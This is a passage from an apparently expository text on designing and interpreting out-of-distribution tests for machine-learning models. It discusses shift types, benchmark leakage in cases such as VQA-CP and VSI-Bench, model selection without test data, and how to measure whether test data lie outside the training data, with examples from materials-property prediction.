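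The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake on a reversed picture did ten times as much harm as one on an ordinary picture, the threshold would fall to about 0.7 per cent. Someone who judged each model only by its worse group would choose model A without estimating w.

Similar reversals occur with real networks. In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) trained six types of network to label photographs of celebrities as male or female, with hair colour as the irrelevant feature. To test a diversity shift, they trained the networks on pictures of people with black or blond hair and tested them on pictures of people with brown or grey hair. Average accuracy was 97.9 per cent on held-out pictures with the familiar colours and 87.8 per cent on those with the new ones. To test a correlation shift,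 they linked hair colour to gender in the training pictures and changed the link in the test pictures. Average accuracy fell from 99.1 to 28.3 per cent.

The ranking of the networks also changed. ResNeXt50 came fifth of six on the new hair colours and first when the link changed. Hu and colleagues trained the networks separately for each version, so this compares network types, not finished models. With only six networks, the exact order may not mean much. But the difference between a fall of 10 points and a fall of 71 is much too large to be due to sampling chance, and both falls involved the same collection of photographs and the same irrelevant feature.

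In a broader comparison, Ye and colleagues tested ERM against 15 training methods designed for out-of-distribution generalisation. They used four datasets with mainly diversity shift and three with mainly correlation shift. On each dataset, a method gained a point if its accuracy was above ERM's by more than the margin of error, and lost a point if it was below by more than that margin. No method finished ahead of ERM on both kinds of shift. Three finished ahead on diversity shift but behind on correlation shift, and two did the reverse.

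Many of the differences were about a percentage point, so other datasets might well produce a different order. The order also depends on the scoring rule. Invariant risk minimisation, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, scored 60.2 per cent on Colored MNIST, against 29.9 per cent for ERM. It lost to ERM by 1.8 percentage points on a dataset of faces and roughly tied with it on photographs of animals and vehicles. The two methods are therefore level on correlation shift if we count wins and losses, but invariant risk minimisation leads by almost ten percentage points in average accuracy, and nearly all of that lead comes from Colored MNIST. A designer who combines several shifts into one number has to choose weights for them, just as the designer of the colour test has to choose w.

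The kind of shift also affects how detection methods rank. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compares two approaches on 14 pairs of English datasets. One measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and the other measures how unsure a classifier is of its answer. Measuring improbability worked better when background features such as style had changed, and measuring the classifier's uncertainty worked better when the texts belonged to new classes.

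### Testing the task instead of forecasting deployment

Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by testing the task directly instead of trying to imitate deployment. For example, a developer might want a model to read a program's code and describe what the program will do. A random split of Python programs shows whether the model can do this for similar Python programs. To find out whether it has learned the general task, the developer can train it on Python and test it on Java. If the developer only intends the model to handle Python, the test should use Python programs with a very different style and purpose from those in the training data. In both cases, the test data should differ from the training data as much as the task allows.

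This is a good defence of stipulating the test distribution. The developer decides what the task is, so the unknown deployment distribution is no objection to the test. A distant test can also separate explanations that a nearby one cannot. Suppose a model with a general grasp of programs has a 90 per cent chance of passing a test in either Python or Java, while a model that has only picked up the habits of Python programmers has a 90 per cent chance in Python but a 10 per cent chance in Java. A pass in Python then doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, but a pass in Java is nine times as likely if the model has the general grasp.

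An early test of this kind is SCAN, a dataset that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018. It contains about 20,000 simple commands and the actions they require. For example, "jump twice" requires two jumps, and "walk left" requires a left turn and then a step. A small grammar generates all the commands, so the designers knew exactly what the task included. The task had no real-world use that the test needed to resemble. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, a type common before today's language models. On a random split, the best networks carried out more than 99 per cent of the test commands correctly.

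Lake and Baroni then split the commands by structure. When the training commands required at most 22 actions and the test commands required 24 or more, the best network was right about 21 per cent of the time. In another split, the networks saw "jump" only on its own during training, but saw other verbs in all their combinations. The best network was right on about 1 per cent of commands that combined "jump" with other words. A person who understood "walk twice" and "jump" would also understand "jump twice". *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) places Lake and Baroni's work among a series of studies that found such failures in models with excellent scores on random splits.

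SCAN disproved the claim that these networks had learned the grammar, regardless of how often people actually say "jump twice". The definition of the task determines which inputs the claim covers. If a developer says that a model understands programs, the claim covers Java. A developer who does not want to defend the model's performance on Java can narrow the claim to Python.

Stipulation does not determine how often the distant cases occur. A company whose customers submit Python 99 per cent of the time may reasonably prefer a model that is slightly better at Python and very poor at Java. The calculation is the same as for colour, with Java programs in place of reversed pictures.

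It also doesn't determine which distant test to use, and SCAN shows how much that choice can matter. Lake and Baroni repeated the "jump" experiment with "turn left" as the command that appeared only on its own in training. This time, the best network was about 90 per cent accurate. Each test held back the combinations that used one command, and those combinations were clearly part of the task. A designer who had tried only "turn left" might have concluded that the networks coped well with new combinations. The networks probably did better on "turn left" because commands such as "walk left" also involve a left turn, so they had produced that action in many contexts during training, whereas they had only produced a jump alone.

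Choosing the test data farthest from the training data does not guarantee a hard test, and which data are farthest can depend on how distance is measured. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) took classifiers trained on artificial radar images and tested them on real radar images, radar images from another angle, other kinds of image and random noise. A detection method's score for how unusual each dataset was did not reliably predict how well the classifiers did on it. The result covers only one detection method and one task, but it is a reason not to rely on a distance score to choose the test.

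Designers can instead build a series of tests that differ from the training data by increasing amounts. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) does this with operations on strings of letters. One operation shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. Another moves the first letter to the end, so NCCY becomes CCYN. The first tests use sequences of operations that the model saw in training. Later tests use new sequences that include some familiar operations, and the last use sequences in which none of the operations are familiar. The designer can then see at which step performance falls and what changed at that step.

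Some tests far from the training data are unfair even though they are inside the task. In Python, 7/2 is 3.5, but in Java it is 3. A model that had seen only Python could not work out the Java result from the code, however well it understood programs. Before treating a failure as a weakness in the model, the designer should check that the training data or the question contained enough information to answer correctly.

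### Writing down the scope

People often leave out a result's limits when they summarise it. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) compared a model that adds together smooth curves with LightGBM, a popular method that combines decision trees. They cut a region out of the middle of each of 40 tabular datasets, trained both models on the rest and tested them on the missing region. An automatic search made the missing regions progressively harder. The smooth-curve model's performance fell significantly less than LightGBM's.

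Dimitriadis and colleagues state in their introduction that they study only diversity shift, but in the abstract they write, without this limit, that their model outperforms LightGBM under distribution shift. A reader of the abstract alone might expect the model to handle reversed correlations too, which the study did not test. Training data also surrounded each missing region, so the result may not extend to values outside the training range.

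Farquhar and Gal offer researchers a template for describing the scope of the shift they consider. A designer can cover the essentials in four entries, here for a test of the cow-and-camel classifier:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Training reference | 1,000 photographs of cows, 950 on grass and 50 on sand, and 1,000 of camels, 950 on sand and 50 on grass |
| Shift | The same two backgrounds with the proportions reversed, which is a correlation shift |
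| Reason for choosing it | The developer claims that the classifier recognises the animal and not the scenery. The proportions are not a forecast of deployment |
| Shifts not covered | Backgrounds absent from training, such as snow; pictures taken at night; other species |

The designer should specify the training data that the test is compared with, because the same test may be out-of-distribution for one model and in-distribution for another. An evaluator who has not seen the training data should name the model and state what they assumed about the data. To describe the shift, the designer should report the size of each group and the model's score on it, so that readers can apply their own weights.

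The reason for choosing a shift determines what readers can conclude from the result. If the test is meant to forecast performance in deployment, readers can ask for evidence that such cases occur about as often there as in the test. If it is meant to test a claim about the task, the frequency does not matter, but the cases must be ones the claim covers. If it is meant to check a suspected weakness, a good score is reassuring about that weakness and little else.

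No list of the shifts a test doesn't cover can be complete. The most useful entries are the shifts a reader would otherwise assume the test covered. For the cow-and-camel test, that means snowy backgrounds, because "recognises the animal and not the scenery" sounds as if it applies to every background.

Designers should write all four entries before they see any scores. In the colour example, someone who knew the two models' results could make model B win by setting the share of reversed pictures at 5 per cent, or make model A win by setting it at 10 per cent, and could find a plausible reason for either percentage.

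## Keeping knowledge of the test's construction out of the score

Readers need a description of a test's shift to interpret the score, but developers can learn from the same description what the test data will look like. Nobody can give them such a description of deployment data. Suppose the designer of the cow-and-camel test announces that the test will reverse the training proportions, so that 95 per cent of the cows are on sand and 95 per cent of the camels are on grass. A developer can then write a classifier that answers "cow" for sand and "camel" for grass. It will score 95 per cent on the shifted test using only the background, and 5 per cent on pictures like those in training.

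Few developers would do this openly, but a more sophisticated method can rest on the same assumption. For example, a training method might push a model away from whatever answer the background suggests. This helps when the background is misleading, as it is in this test. A good score may then mean only that the developer assumed the same change as the test's designer.

### A benchmark with reversed answers

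The best-documented case comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a photograph, usually by picking from a list of a thousand or more answers. Models can often guess the answer from the wording of the question. In 2018 Aishwarya Agrawal and colleagues built a benchmark called VQA-CP, for "changing priors", on which such guesses would fail. They redivided the questions in an existing dataset, VQA v2, between training and test.

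*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) describes how Agrawal and colleagues divided the questions between training and test. Each question belongs to one of 65 types according to its first few words, such as "Is there a". Agrawal and colleagues grouped all examples with the same type and the same answer, and assigned each group at random to training or test. They also made sure that most words in the test questions appeared in some training questions. If the "Is there a" questions with the answer "yes" go to training and those with the answer "no" go to the test, a model learns to say "yes" and then faces a test where the answer is usually "no". Across the dataset, the frequency of an answer within a question type in the test was roughly the inverse of its frequency in training.

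To measure how much a program could gain from this regularity, Teney and colleagues wrote one that ignores the image and uses only the opening words of the question. It counts how often each answer followed those words in training, then picks an answer at random with probability inversely proportional to its count. Suppose that, for some opening words, "yes" was right for 90 of 100 training questions and "no" for the other 10. The program then answers "no" 90 per cent of the time. If "no" is also right for 90 per cent of the test questions with that opening, the program is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent, of the time. A program that guessed with the training frequencies would be right 18 per cent of the time.

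On the real test, the program scored 83.25 per cent on yes/no questions and 49.30 per cent on questions answered with a number. The best published scores in the paper's comparison were 72.78 and 31.12 per cent. The program got almost none of the remaining questions right, because they have too many plausible answers to guess from. Its overall accuracy was only 31.81 per cent, against 52.01 per cent for the best published method. However, a simple classifier can identify which of these kinds of answer a question needs with more than 99 per cent accuracy, so a developer could use the guessing program for yes/no and number questions and a real model for the rest.

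Teney and colleagues also made an ordinary trained network give its second choice of answer instead of its first. For a yes/no question, this usually turns a "yes" into a "no" or the reverse. Accuracy on the yes/no questions in the test rose from 42.98 to 82.44 per cent. They had also set aside 8,000 examples from the training set, which kept the training proportions, and accuracy on the yes/no questions among these fell from 79.45 to 44.12 per cent.

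Teney and colleagues also tried a method closer to the published ones. They gave the network extra training examples in which each question came with a random image, and penalised it for still favouring the right answer, which nothing in the image supported. With a heavy penalty, overall test accuracy reached 55.37 per cent, higher than any published method in the comparison, but accuracy on the held-out training examples fell from 64.73 to 54.24 per cent. A lighter penalty raised accuracy on the hard-to-guess questions by about two points and lowered it on familiar data by about the same amount. They took this as a sign of some real improvement in generalisation, so the published methods may have had some value too.

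### How researchers missed the problem

Most of the published methods relied on knowledge of how the test had been built. Some used the opening words of the question directly, and one used the same question types that had determined the split. Others weakened the link between question and answer in general, which helps when the test reverses that link. Many of these methods would have failed or needed considerable rework if the bias had been elsewhere, such as in the images.

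VQA-CP also had no official validation set, so most researchers used the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Someone who does this can unintentionally exploit the reversed answers by keeping whichever version scores best. Teney and colleagues deliberately followed this practice in their own experiments and reported each network at the point in training where its test score was highest.

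Researchers did check that their methods still worked on ordinary data, but they retrained their models on VQA v2 first. The makers of VQA v2 had paired each question with two images that lead to different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common in it. A method that inverts the training frequencies has little to invert there. The table gives accuracy on yes/no questions, in per cent:

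| Method | Shifted test | Held-out training examples | VQA v2, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing with training frequencies | 25.87 | 70.10 | 65.55 |
| Guessing with inverted frequencies | 83.25 | 55.36 | 64.11 |
| Ordinary network | 42.98 | 79.45 | 77.66 |
| Network with first choice blocked | 82.44 | 44.12 | 48.22 |
| Network with heavy random-image penalty | 83.89 | 64.22 | 76.53 |

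On the held-out training examples, the heavy penalty costs the network 15 points. After retraining on VQA v2 it appears to cost only about one point, so a researcher who looked only at that column would have concluded that the method did almost no harm. (Retraining does reveal the damage from blocking the first choice.)

Teney and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the same trained model on both the shifted test and a random sample held out from its training data. They also advise focusing on questions that are hard to guess, tuning the baseline as carefully as the new method, and averaging small differences over several training runs. For new benchmarks, they suggest including shifts of several kinds and degrees, as well as counterfactual examples, in which a change to the question or image should change the answer.

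Teney and colleagues also noticed a possible leak that none of these steps would remove. Two methods learned from records of which parts of an image people had looked at. The records covered only some of the training questions, and the answers to those questions happened to be distributed more like the test answers. As far as they knew, nobody had investigated how much the methods gained from this.

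### Choosing a model without seeing the shift

Developers need validation data to choose settings, but a shift makes suitable data hard to find. Validation data from the training distribution contain the same spurious correlations as the training set. A developer using them to choose between the colour and shape models in the earlier example would keep the colour model, which does badly once the relation between colour and answer is reversed. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes the same pattern in real training runs, where versions of a model with high validation accuracy did badly on the shifted test. Validation data from the test distribution would lead the developer to choose the shape model, but only by revealing the shift.

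Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ways of choosing settings. They built DomainBed, a collection of datasets and software for testing methods that learn from several domains, meaning sources of data such as different cameras. In each experiment they hid one domain for testing and trained on the others. The table shows the options, what each assumes, and the resulting accuracy, in per cent, of ordinary training (ERM) and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on Colored MNIST, averaged over the hidden domains:

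| Source of validation data | Assumption | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A held-out part of every training domain | The test domain is similar to the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | Training and test domains come from one wider population of domains | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| The test domain | The developer has access to test data | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM beats ERM by almost 12 points if the developer can consult the test domain when choosing settings, but has no lead if the developer uses held-out training data. Ye and colleagues also found that IRM beat ERM by a wide margin on this dataset, but to interpret such a result, readers need to know how the researchers chose the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, using nine methods on seven datasets. No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point, whichever source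 of validation data they used.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" does not consider selection on the test domain a valid way to compare methods, and it asks researchers who use it to say so and to limit their access to the test data. Its own experiments allowed each method 20 scores from the test domain and no early stopping. Such a limit prevents a developer from simply training on the test data, but 20 scores can still reveal a lot. For example, if a model that relies on colour scores 10 per cent on a test with two possible answers, that score alone shows that the relation between colour and answer is reversed.

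Reusing a test set is riskier when the test data are shifted than when they are i.i.d. In the i.i.d. case, Recht and colleagues found little sign that years of competition on the same ImageNet pictures had inflated the scores. Teney and colleagues point out that the settings that suit a shifted test are likely to differ greatly from those that suit the training data, so a developer gains much more from seeing test scores. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that methods with more settings and training tricks have more freedom to adapt to the test, which can make them look better than simpler ones.

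Leaving out one training domain at a time lets the developer measure a model's performance under a shift without using the test data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies this idea to classifiers that detect malicious prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one classifier scored 0.997 on held-out prompts from its training datasets, but 0.912 on entire datasets left out of training one at a time. However, this method covers only differences between the domains the developer already has, and the test may differ from all of them in another way. It also leaves less data for training. In DomainBed, choosing models this way gave worse results than choosing them with ordinary held-out data on several datasets, and much worse results on Colored MNIST.

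Group labels can leak some information about the shift into the score. A researcher may choose the settings that give the best accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as cows on sand. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that this counts as using test information when a method is said not to need group labels. For fairness, the paper uses held-out training data for its own comparisons, but it acknowledges that such data may not be the best guide to performance under a shift.

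Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that choosing a method's settings is part of the learning problem, and that the method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose them. Any rule for choosing them assumes something about how the test data relate to the training data. If the inventors state the rule in advance, the test can at least measure the method and the rule together.

### Detectors tuned to the expected outliers

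The same fault affects tests of OOD detection, in which a detector must flag unfamiliar inputs. Researchers once tested many detectors on two datasets, one familiar and one unfamiliar, and used examples from both to train the detector or set its threshold. In deployment, unfamiliar inputs may look nothing like those in the unfamiliar dataset.

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) proposed OD-test, a procedure that uses three datasets. The developer fits the detector using familiar data and a second, unfamiliar dataset. The evaluator then measures whether the detector can separate the familiar data from a third dataset. Shafaei and colleagues ran each method on 308 combinations of image datasets. A classifier trained to separate the first two datasets did so almost perfectly on new pictures from both, but its average accuracy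 fell to 68 per cent when the unfamiliar pictures came from the third dataset. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The methods with the most freedom to fit the second dataset tended to lose the most accuracy on the third. Even the best method on realistic images averaged less than 80 per cent.

A detector that was never shown outliers can still be specialised if its inventors had one kind in mind. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on BROAD, a benchmark of twelve datasets with five types of unfamiliar picture. The scores below are for one type of network, a vision transformer. Each score is the percentage chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random ordinary one, so 50 is equivalent to guessing.

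| Detector | New classes | Adversarial changes | Computer-generated | Blur, noise and similar | Several objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 95.8 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 79.8 | 68.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 89.2 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 95.6 | 26.1 |
| DICE | 55.7 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 61.2 |
| Combination of eight detectors | 95.0 | 82.7 | 78.5 | 92.8 | 73.3 |

Adversarial changes are small alterations calculated to make a network fail. The last column covers pictures with objects from at least two of the classifier's classes, so no single label is right. ViM is excellent at detecting new classes, the usual test for such methods, but only slightly better than guessing on adversarial changes. The Mahalanobis method measures how far a network's internal representation of a picture is from those of training pictures. It does well on both new classes and adversarial changes, but usually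 rates pictures with several objects as more normal than ordinary ones. Guille-Escuret and colleagues concluded that detectors reliably catch only the unexpected inputs "that they have been specifically designed to expect". Their combination, which they fitted without unfamiliar pictures, had the best average but was rarely the best on any one type.

More recent work still has this limitation. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) introduced a detector for text, set to accept 95 per cent of familiar inputs. For a model that summarises BBC news, the detector let through an average of 4.67 per cent of unfamiliar texts from four sources, such as Reddit posts and casual dialogues, compared with 27.84 per cent for the best earlier method. For a translation model and eight unfamiliar sources, it let through 70.37 per cent, a modest improvement on the earlier 77.08 per cent. Hofmann and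 colleagues acknowledge that most of this evidence may not carry over to other unfamiliar inputs, because "a large portion of plausible OOD inputs remains untested". They also note that when developers train the detector on sample outliers, the choice of sample determines where it sets the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Mistakes in construction can also make a good detector score badly. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that labeled one class of document unfamiliar although the model had trained on it. A detector that correctly treated those documents as familiar scored 0.326, worse than guessing. When the researchers retrained the model without that class, the score rose to 0.911.

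### Recent cases

Models could exploit the construction of two more recent benchmarks in a similar way, though neither was an out-of-distribution test. VSI-Bench asks about the sizes, positions and numbers of objects in videos of rooms. A program generates most of its questions from templates, and the answer to over half of the counting questions is 2. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, used the same templates to generate 10,000 new questions about other rooms and trained a video model on them. Training raised the model's score on VSI-Bench from 36.7 to 57.1. When the model was tested without the video, training raised its score almost as much, from 25.9 to 44.7. The model had never seen the test questions, but its training questions had the same regularities.

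Brown and colleagues recommend that designers look for such patterns before release. They divide the test questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four of them with the correct answers, and score it on the fifth, repeating this until every question has a score. On VSI-Bench, the text-only model gained 17.9 points from this training. The audit took about 36 minutes on one processor, but fixing the benchmark meant discarding 54 per cent of its questions, which they did with hand-written filters. On the remaining questions, the trained video model scored 32.0 without video, down from 44.7. The filters removed 86 per cent of one type of question and only 2 per cent of another, so the new version measures a different mix of skills. A clean audit would also not rule out patterns in the images, or patterns that a stronger text model could find.

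The other case is TruthfulQA, which tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that simple rules, such as picking the answer unlike the others, could in theory score 79.6 per cent on its multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. A working version scored about 67 per cent. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, explained that they had written many of the reference answers as paraphrases of one another to help people grade free-form answers. When other researchers later showed models all the options at once, the paraphrases revealed which answers were wrong. Evans and colleagues released a version with only two options per question. Models' scores on it closely matched their scores on the old one, so the models had probably not been relying on this pattern much.

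### Safeguards and their costs

The easiest safeguard is to score the same model on both ordinary and shifted data. In the earlier example, guessing with inverted frequencies is right 82 per cent of the time on the reversed questions and 18 per cent on ordinary ones, so it averages 50 per cent, no better than chance. The designer has to hold back some training data and require that nobody retrain the model between the two tests. An outside evaluator who has no sample of the training data can only approximate the test on ordinary data.

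Using several different kinds of shift makes a test harder to pass with a single assumption. Designers can often do this without collecting new data. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the paths of moving objects such as cars, divides one collection of traffic scenes in several ways. The designer picks a characteristic of the scenes, reserves the scenes at one extreme for the test and trains on the rest, then repeats this with another characteristic. Each division requires a newly trained model, which is practical for small models but not for the largest. The shifts should also vary in degree. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) sorted problems into five sets by how far their meaning was from a core set. Language models trained by reinforcement learning improved on the nearest problems and got worse on the farthest. Each set had only 80 problems, so the standard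 error of a score can exceed five points, and the overall trend is more reliable than any one result.

A designer can also keep the test questions secret, but this has to start before release because it is hard to find out afterwards what a model has seen. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried existing detection methods on a model known to have trained on one part of a mathematics benchmark but not another, and none could reliably tell the two parts apart. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, keeps 500 questions secret and publishes 498 similar ones. A model that does much better on the public questions has probably trained on them. The benchmark also has 672 questions in reserve, enough to replace the secret set once if it leaks.

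Publishing a matching set works for NitiBench+, but in an out-of-distribution test it would show developers the shift. Keeping the questions secret is also not enough if the rule behind them is public. The guessing program for VQA-CP needed only the information that the test answers were roughly reversed, not the answers themselves. The designer would have to keep the choice of shift secret too, or choose it after developers have submitted their models. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents for discrimination, states that its private set of cases protects against contamination but not against every form of gaming, and only for entries that the organisers can rerun.

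Even when a test is secret, each score reveals some information about it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated scoring on the same hidden data as one way test information reaches a model. Organisers can add random noise to the scores they report, an option Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention, or allow each developer only one score. The strictest version is a single-use test, which the organisers retire after one round. They then need new data for every round, and scores from different rounds are hard to compare because a new test may be harder than the last one, as ImageNetV2 was.

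Secrecy also makes a test harder to check. Teney and colleagues could expose the problems with VQA-CP because Agrawal and colleagues had published the data and how they had split it. Organisers of a secret test can give an independent auditor access while the test is in use, and publish the questions and the rule behind them after retiring it.

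## Checking that the test data lie outside the training data

Keeping a test secret stops developers from preparing for it but doesn't make its data different from the training data. Designers often assume the data are different because the training set lacks a category that matters to people, such as a chemical element or a style of drawing. The model may still have learned from many examples that resemble the test data in every way that affects its answers.

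### Leaving out a chemical element

*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Communications Materials*, 2025) examined this assumption in more than 700 tests. The models mainly predicted a material's formation energy, which is roughly the energy gained or lost when it forms from its elements. The data came from three databases of calculated properties: JARVIS (76,000 entries), the Materials Project (146,000) and OQMD (one million).

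For each test, the researchers removed every material with a particular feature, trained the models on the rest and tested them on the removed materials. The feature could be an element, a row or column of the periodic table, or a type of crystal symmetry. Of the five types of model they compared, random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees. GMP is a neural network that uses electron density, ALIGNN is a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds, and LLM-Prop is a language model that takes a written description of the crystal as input.

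They measured performance mainly with R², defined as

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the true values and their average)

A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts the average of the test values scores 0, and a model that does worse than that scores below 0.

When the researchers left out one element of the Materials Project at a time, ALIGNN's R² was above 0.95 in 85 per cent of the tests, and XGBoost's was in 68 per cent. These high scores are surprising because the training data contained no information about how the missing element bonds with any other.

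The 0.95 threshold is not very strict. At an R² of 0.95, a typical error is about 22 per cent (the square root of 0.05) of the standard deviation of the true values. ALIGNN's R² on a random split of the same database is 0.996, which corresponds to about 6 per cent. A model can therefore pass the threshold even if its errors, relative to the spread of the true values, are more than three times as large as on familiar data.

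The models failed on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, and R² was below zero for the first two, but the errors were largely systematic. ALIGNN predicted energies that were too high for hydrogen compounds, but its predictions still correlated with the true values, at 0.7 for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen. The model could still help to rank candidate materials, and someone with a few labelled examples could correct much of the error.

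Tests that left out one type of crystal symmetry were even easier. Space groups were the finest classification of symmetry in the study, and ALIGNN's R² was above 0.95 for every one. Stretching a cubic crystal slightly changes its symmetry class but hardly moves its atoms, so the training data still contained very similar structures after the researchers removed all the cubic ones.

### What the models had already covered

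To explain these results, Li, Rubungo and colleagues looked at each material's representation, the list of numbers that describes it to the model. They used a method called UMAP to turn these lists into points on a flat map, keeping similar materials close together where possible. They then estimated how densely the training materials covered the map around each test material, and counted the test material as outside the training domain if the density was below 0.001. The table shows the share of test materials that were inside:

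| Group left out | Database | Share inside the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| Elements in the fifth row of the periodic table | Materials Project | 93% |
| Materials with five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% |
| Magnesium | JARVIS | 76% |
| Oxygen | JARVIS | 13% |
| Hydrogen | OQMD | 13% |

The map also separated easy from hard materials within a test. R² was close to zero for the oxygen compounds outside the training domain, but above 0.9 for the few inside it. Other researchers had described success on materials with five or more elements as an emergent ability of large networks. Since 92 per cent of these materials were inside the training domain, Li, Rubungo and colleagues concluded that the test mostly measured interpolation, meaning prediction among familiar examples.

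The distinction also affected the results of training the models for longer or on more data. For materials with five or more elements, the error fell steadily as the training set grew. For fluorine, increasing the training set from 100 to 100,000 materials made ALIGNN's predictions worse. For hydrogen in OQMD, the average error grew fivefold as the training set went from 10,000 to a million. The model trained on 1 per cent of the data had errors centred near zero, while those trained on more data increasingly overestimated the energies. A developer who tested only on the easy groups would conclude that more data helps with new chemistry in general.

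For the neural networks, the map is limited as an explanation because the representation comes from the same model whose errors it is supposed to explain. If a network trained without oxygen represents oxygen compounds strangely, they may appear in an empty part of the map and also receive bad predictions, but the map wouldn't show why. The density also predicts the average error of a group much better than the error for any one material. However, a designer can calculate the density before collecting labels, since it requires only the test inputs.

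Data that look familiar can also be new to the model. Li, Rubungo and colleagues set out partly to explain earlier findings that models trained on one version of a materials database did poorly on a later version. Such a change is easy to miss because the new release doesn't introduce an element that was absent from the training data.

### Ways to measure coverage

One simple measure is the distance from each test example to its nearest neighbour in the training data. These distances mean little until the designer compares them with the same distances for held-out examples from the training distribution. For example, if 95 per cent of held-out photographs and 90 per cent of test photographs are within 3 units of their nearest training photograph, most of the test photographs are no further from the training data than those in an ordinary i.i.d. test would be.

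The nearest training example may be an odd one from which the model learned very little. A density estimate takes more of the training data into account. Li, Rubungo and colleagues in effect placed a small hill over every training example on the map and added up the heights of the hills at each test point. The designer has to choose how wide the hills are and what density counts as low.

Other measures compare the whole training set with the whole test set. Ye and colleagues, for example, used a network to distinguish training examples from test examples. If such a network does no better than guessing on new examples, it has not detected a difference between the sets, although a better network might.

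Measures of single examples can disagree with measures of whole collections, as in the cow-and-camel test. The reversed test changes only the proportions of each kind of picture. Because the training set contains 50 cows on sand and 50 camels on grass, every test picture may have a close neighbour in training. A nearest-neighbour check would find nothing new, yet a classifier that uses the background scores only 5 per cent on the test. Li, Rubungo and colleagues call data statistically out-of-distribution if the frequency of some attribute has changed, and representationally out-of-distribution if the data lie outside the region that the training data cover. In their materials tests, only the second kind caused serious trouble. Even so, a designer should not discard a test of correlation shift because its examples are close to the training data.

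### Choosing a representation

All these measures compare examples using some representation of the data, and the choice of representation can determine whether a test example looks new. Suppose the training photographs show cows only on grass and camels only on sand, and a test photograph shows a cow on a beach. The test photograph will be close to the camels on sand if the representation records only the background, and close to the cows on grass if it records only the animal's shape. Only a representation that records both will reveal that the combination is new.

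A representation that kept only the correct label would make every cow look familiar, while one that kept every pixel would make almost every photograph look new. The designer has to decide which differences should matter, just as they decide what the task includes.

In the materials study, LLM-Prop did well on random splits but was the worst of the five models in most tests where an element was missing from the training data. This is probably because it treats the symbol for each element as a separate word, so it has no advance information that magnesium resembles calcium. ALIGNN and the decision trees describe an element by properties such as its place in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons. A missing element may therefore be new to LLM-Prop but lie among familiar elements for ALIGNN, even though both had the same training materials.

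In *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction*, Fu, Omee and Hu (2024) found a similar effect when they changed only how networks encode elements. The usual one-hot encoding gives each element its own position in a list, which makes every pair of elements equally different. Encoding elements by their physical properties instead significantly improved performance on out-of-distribution materials, especially when the training set was small.

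A split that separates materials in one representation may leave them close together in another. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that splits based on overall structure or composition can leave similar arrangements of atoms in the training and test sets. They therefore grouped materials by a description of each atom's surroundings and held out one group at a time. For five of their six datasets, they chose the number of groups that gave the largest prediction error, which was between 5 and 40. This is a reasonable way to make a hard test, but a designer who chooses groups for their difficulty can't then use that difficulty as evidence that the groups lie outside the training data.

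A sensible precaution is to measure coverage in at least two representations, including one that does not come from the model under test. If the results differ, the designer can look at the examples where they differ and decide which kinds of departure from the training data the test was supposed to include.

### Why almost everything lies outside the convex hull

One definition of "outside" that seems to require no thresholds uses the convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains a given set of points. For points on a line, the hull is the stretch between the smallest and the largest. For pins in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. By this definition, a model interpolates when a new example is inside the hull of its training data and extrapolates when it is outside.

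Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued from theory and experiments that interpolation in this sense almost never happens in datasets with more than about 100 dimensions (numbers per example). A small colour photograph has many thousands of dimensions.

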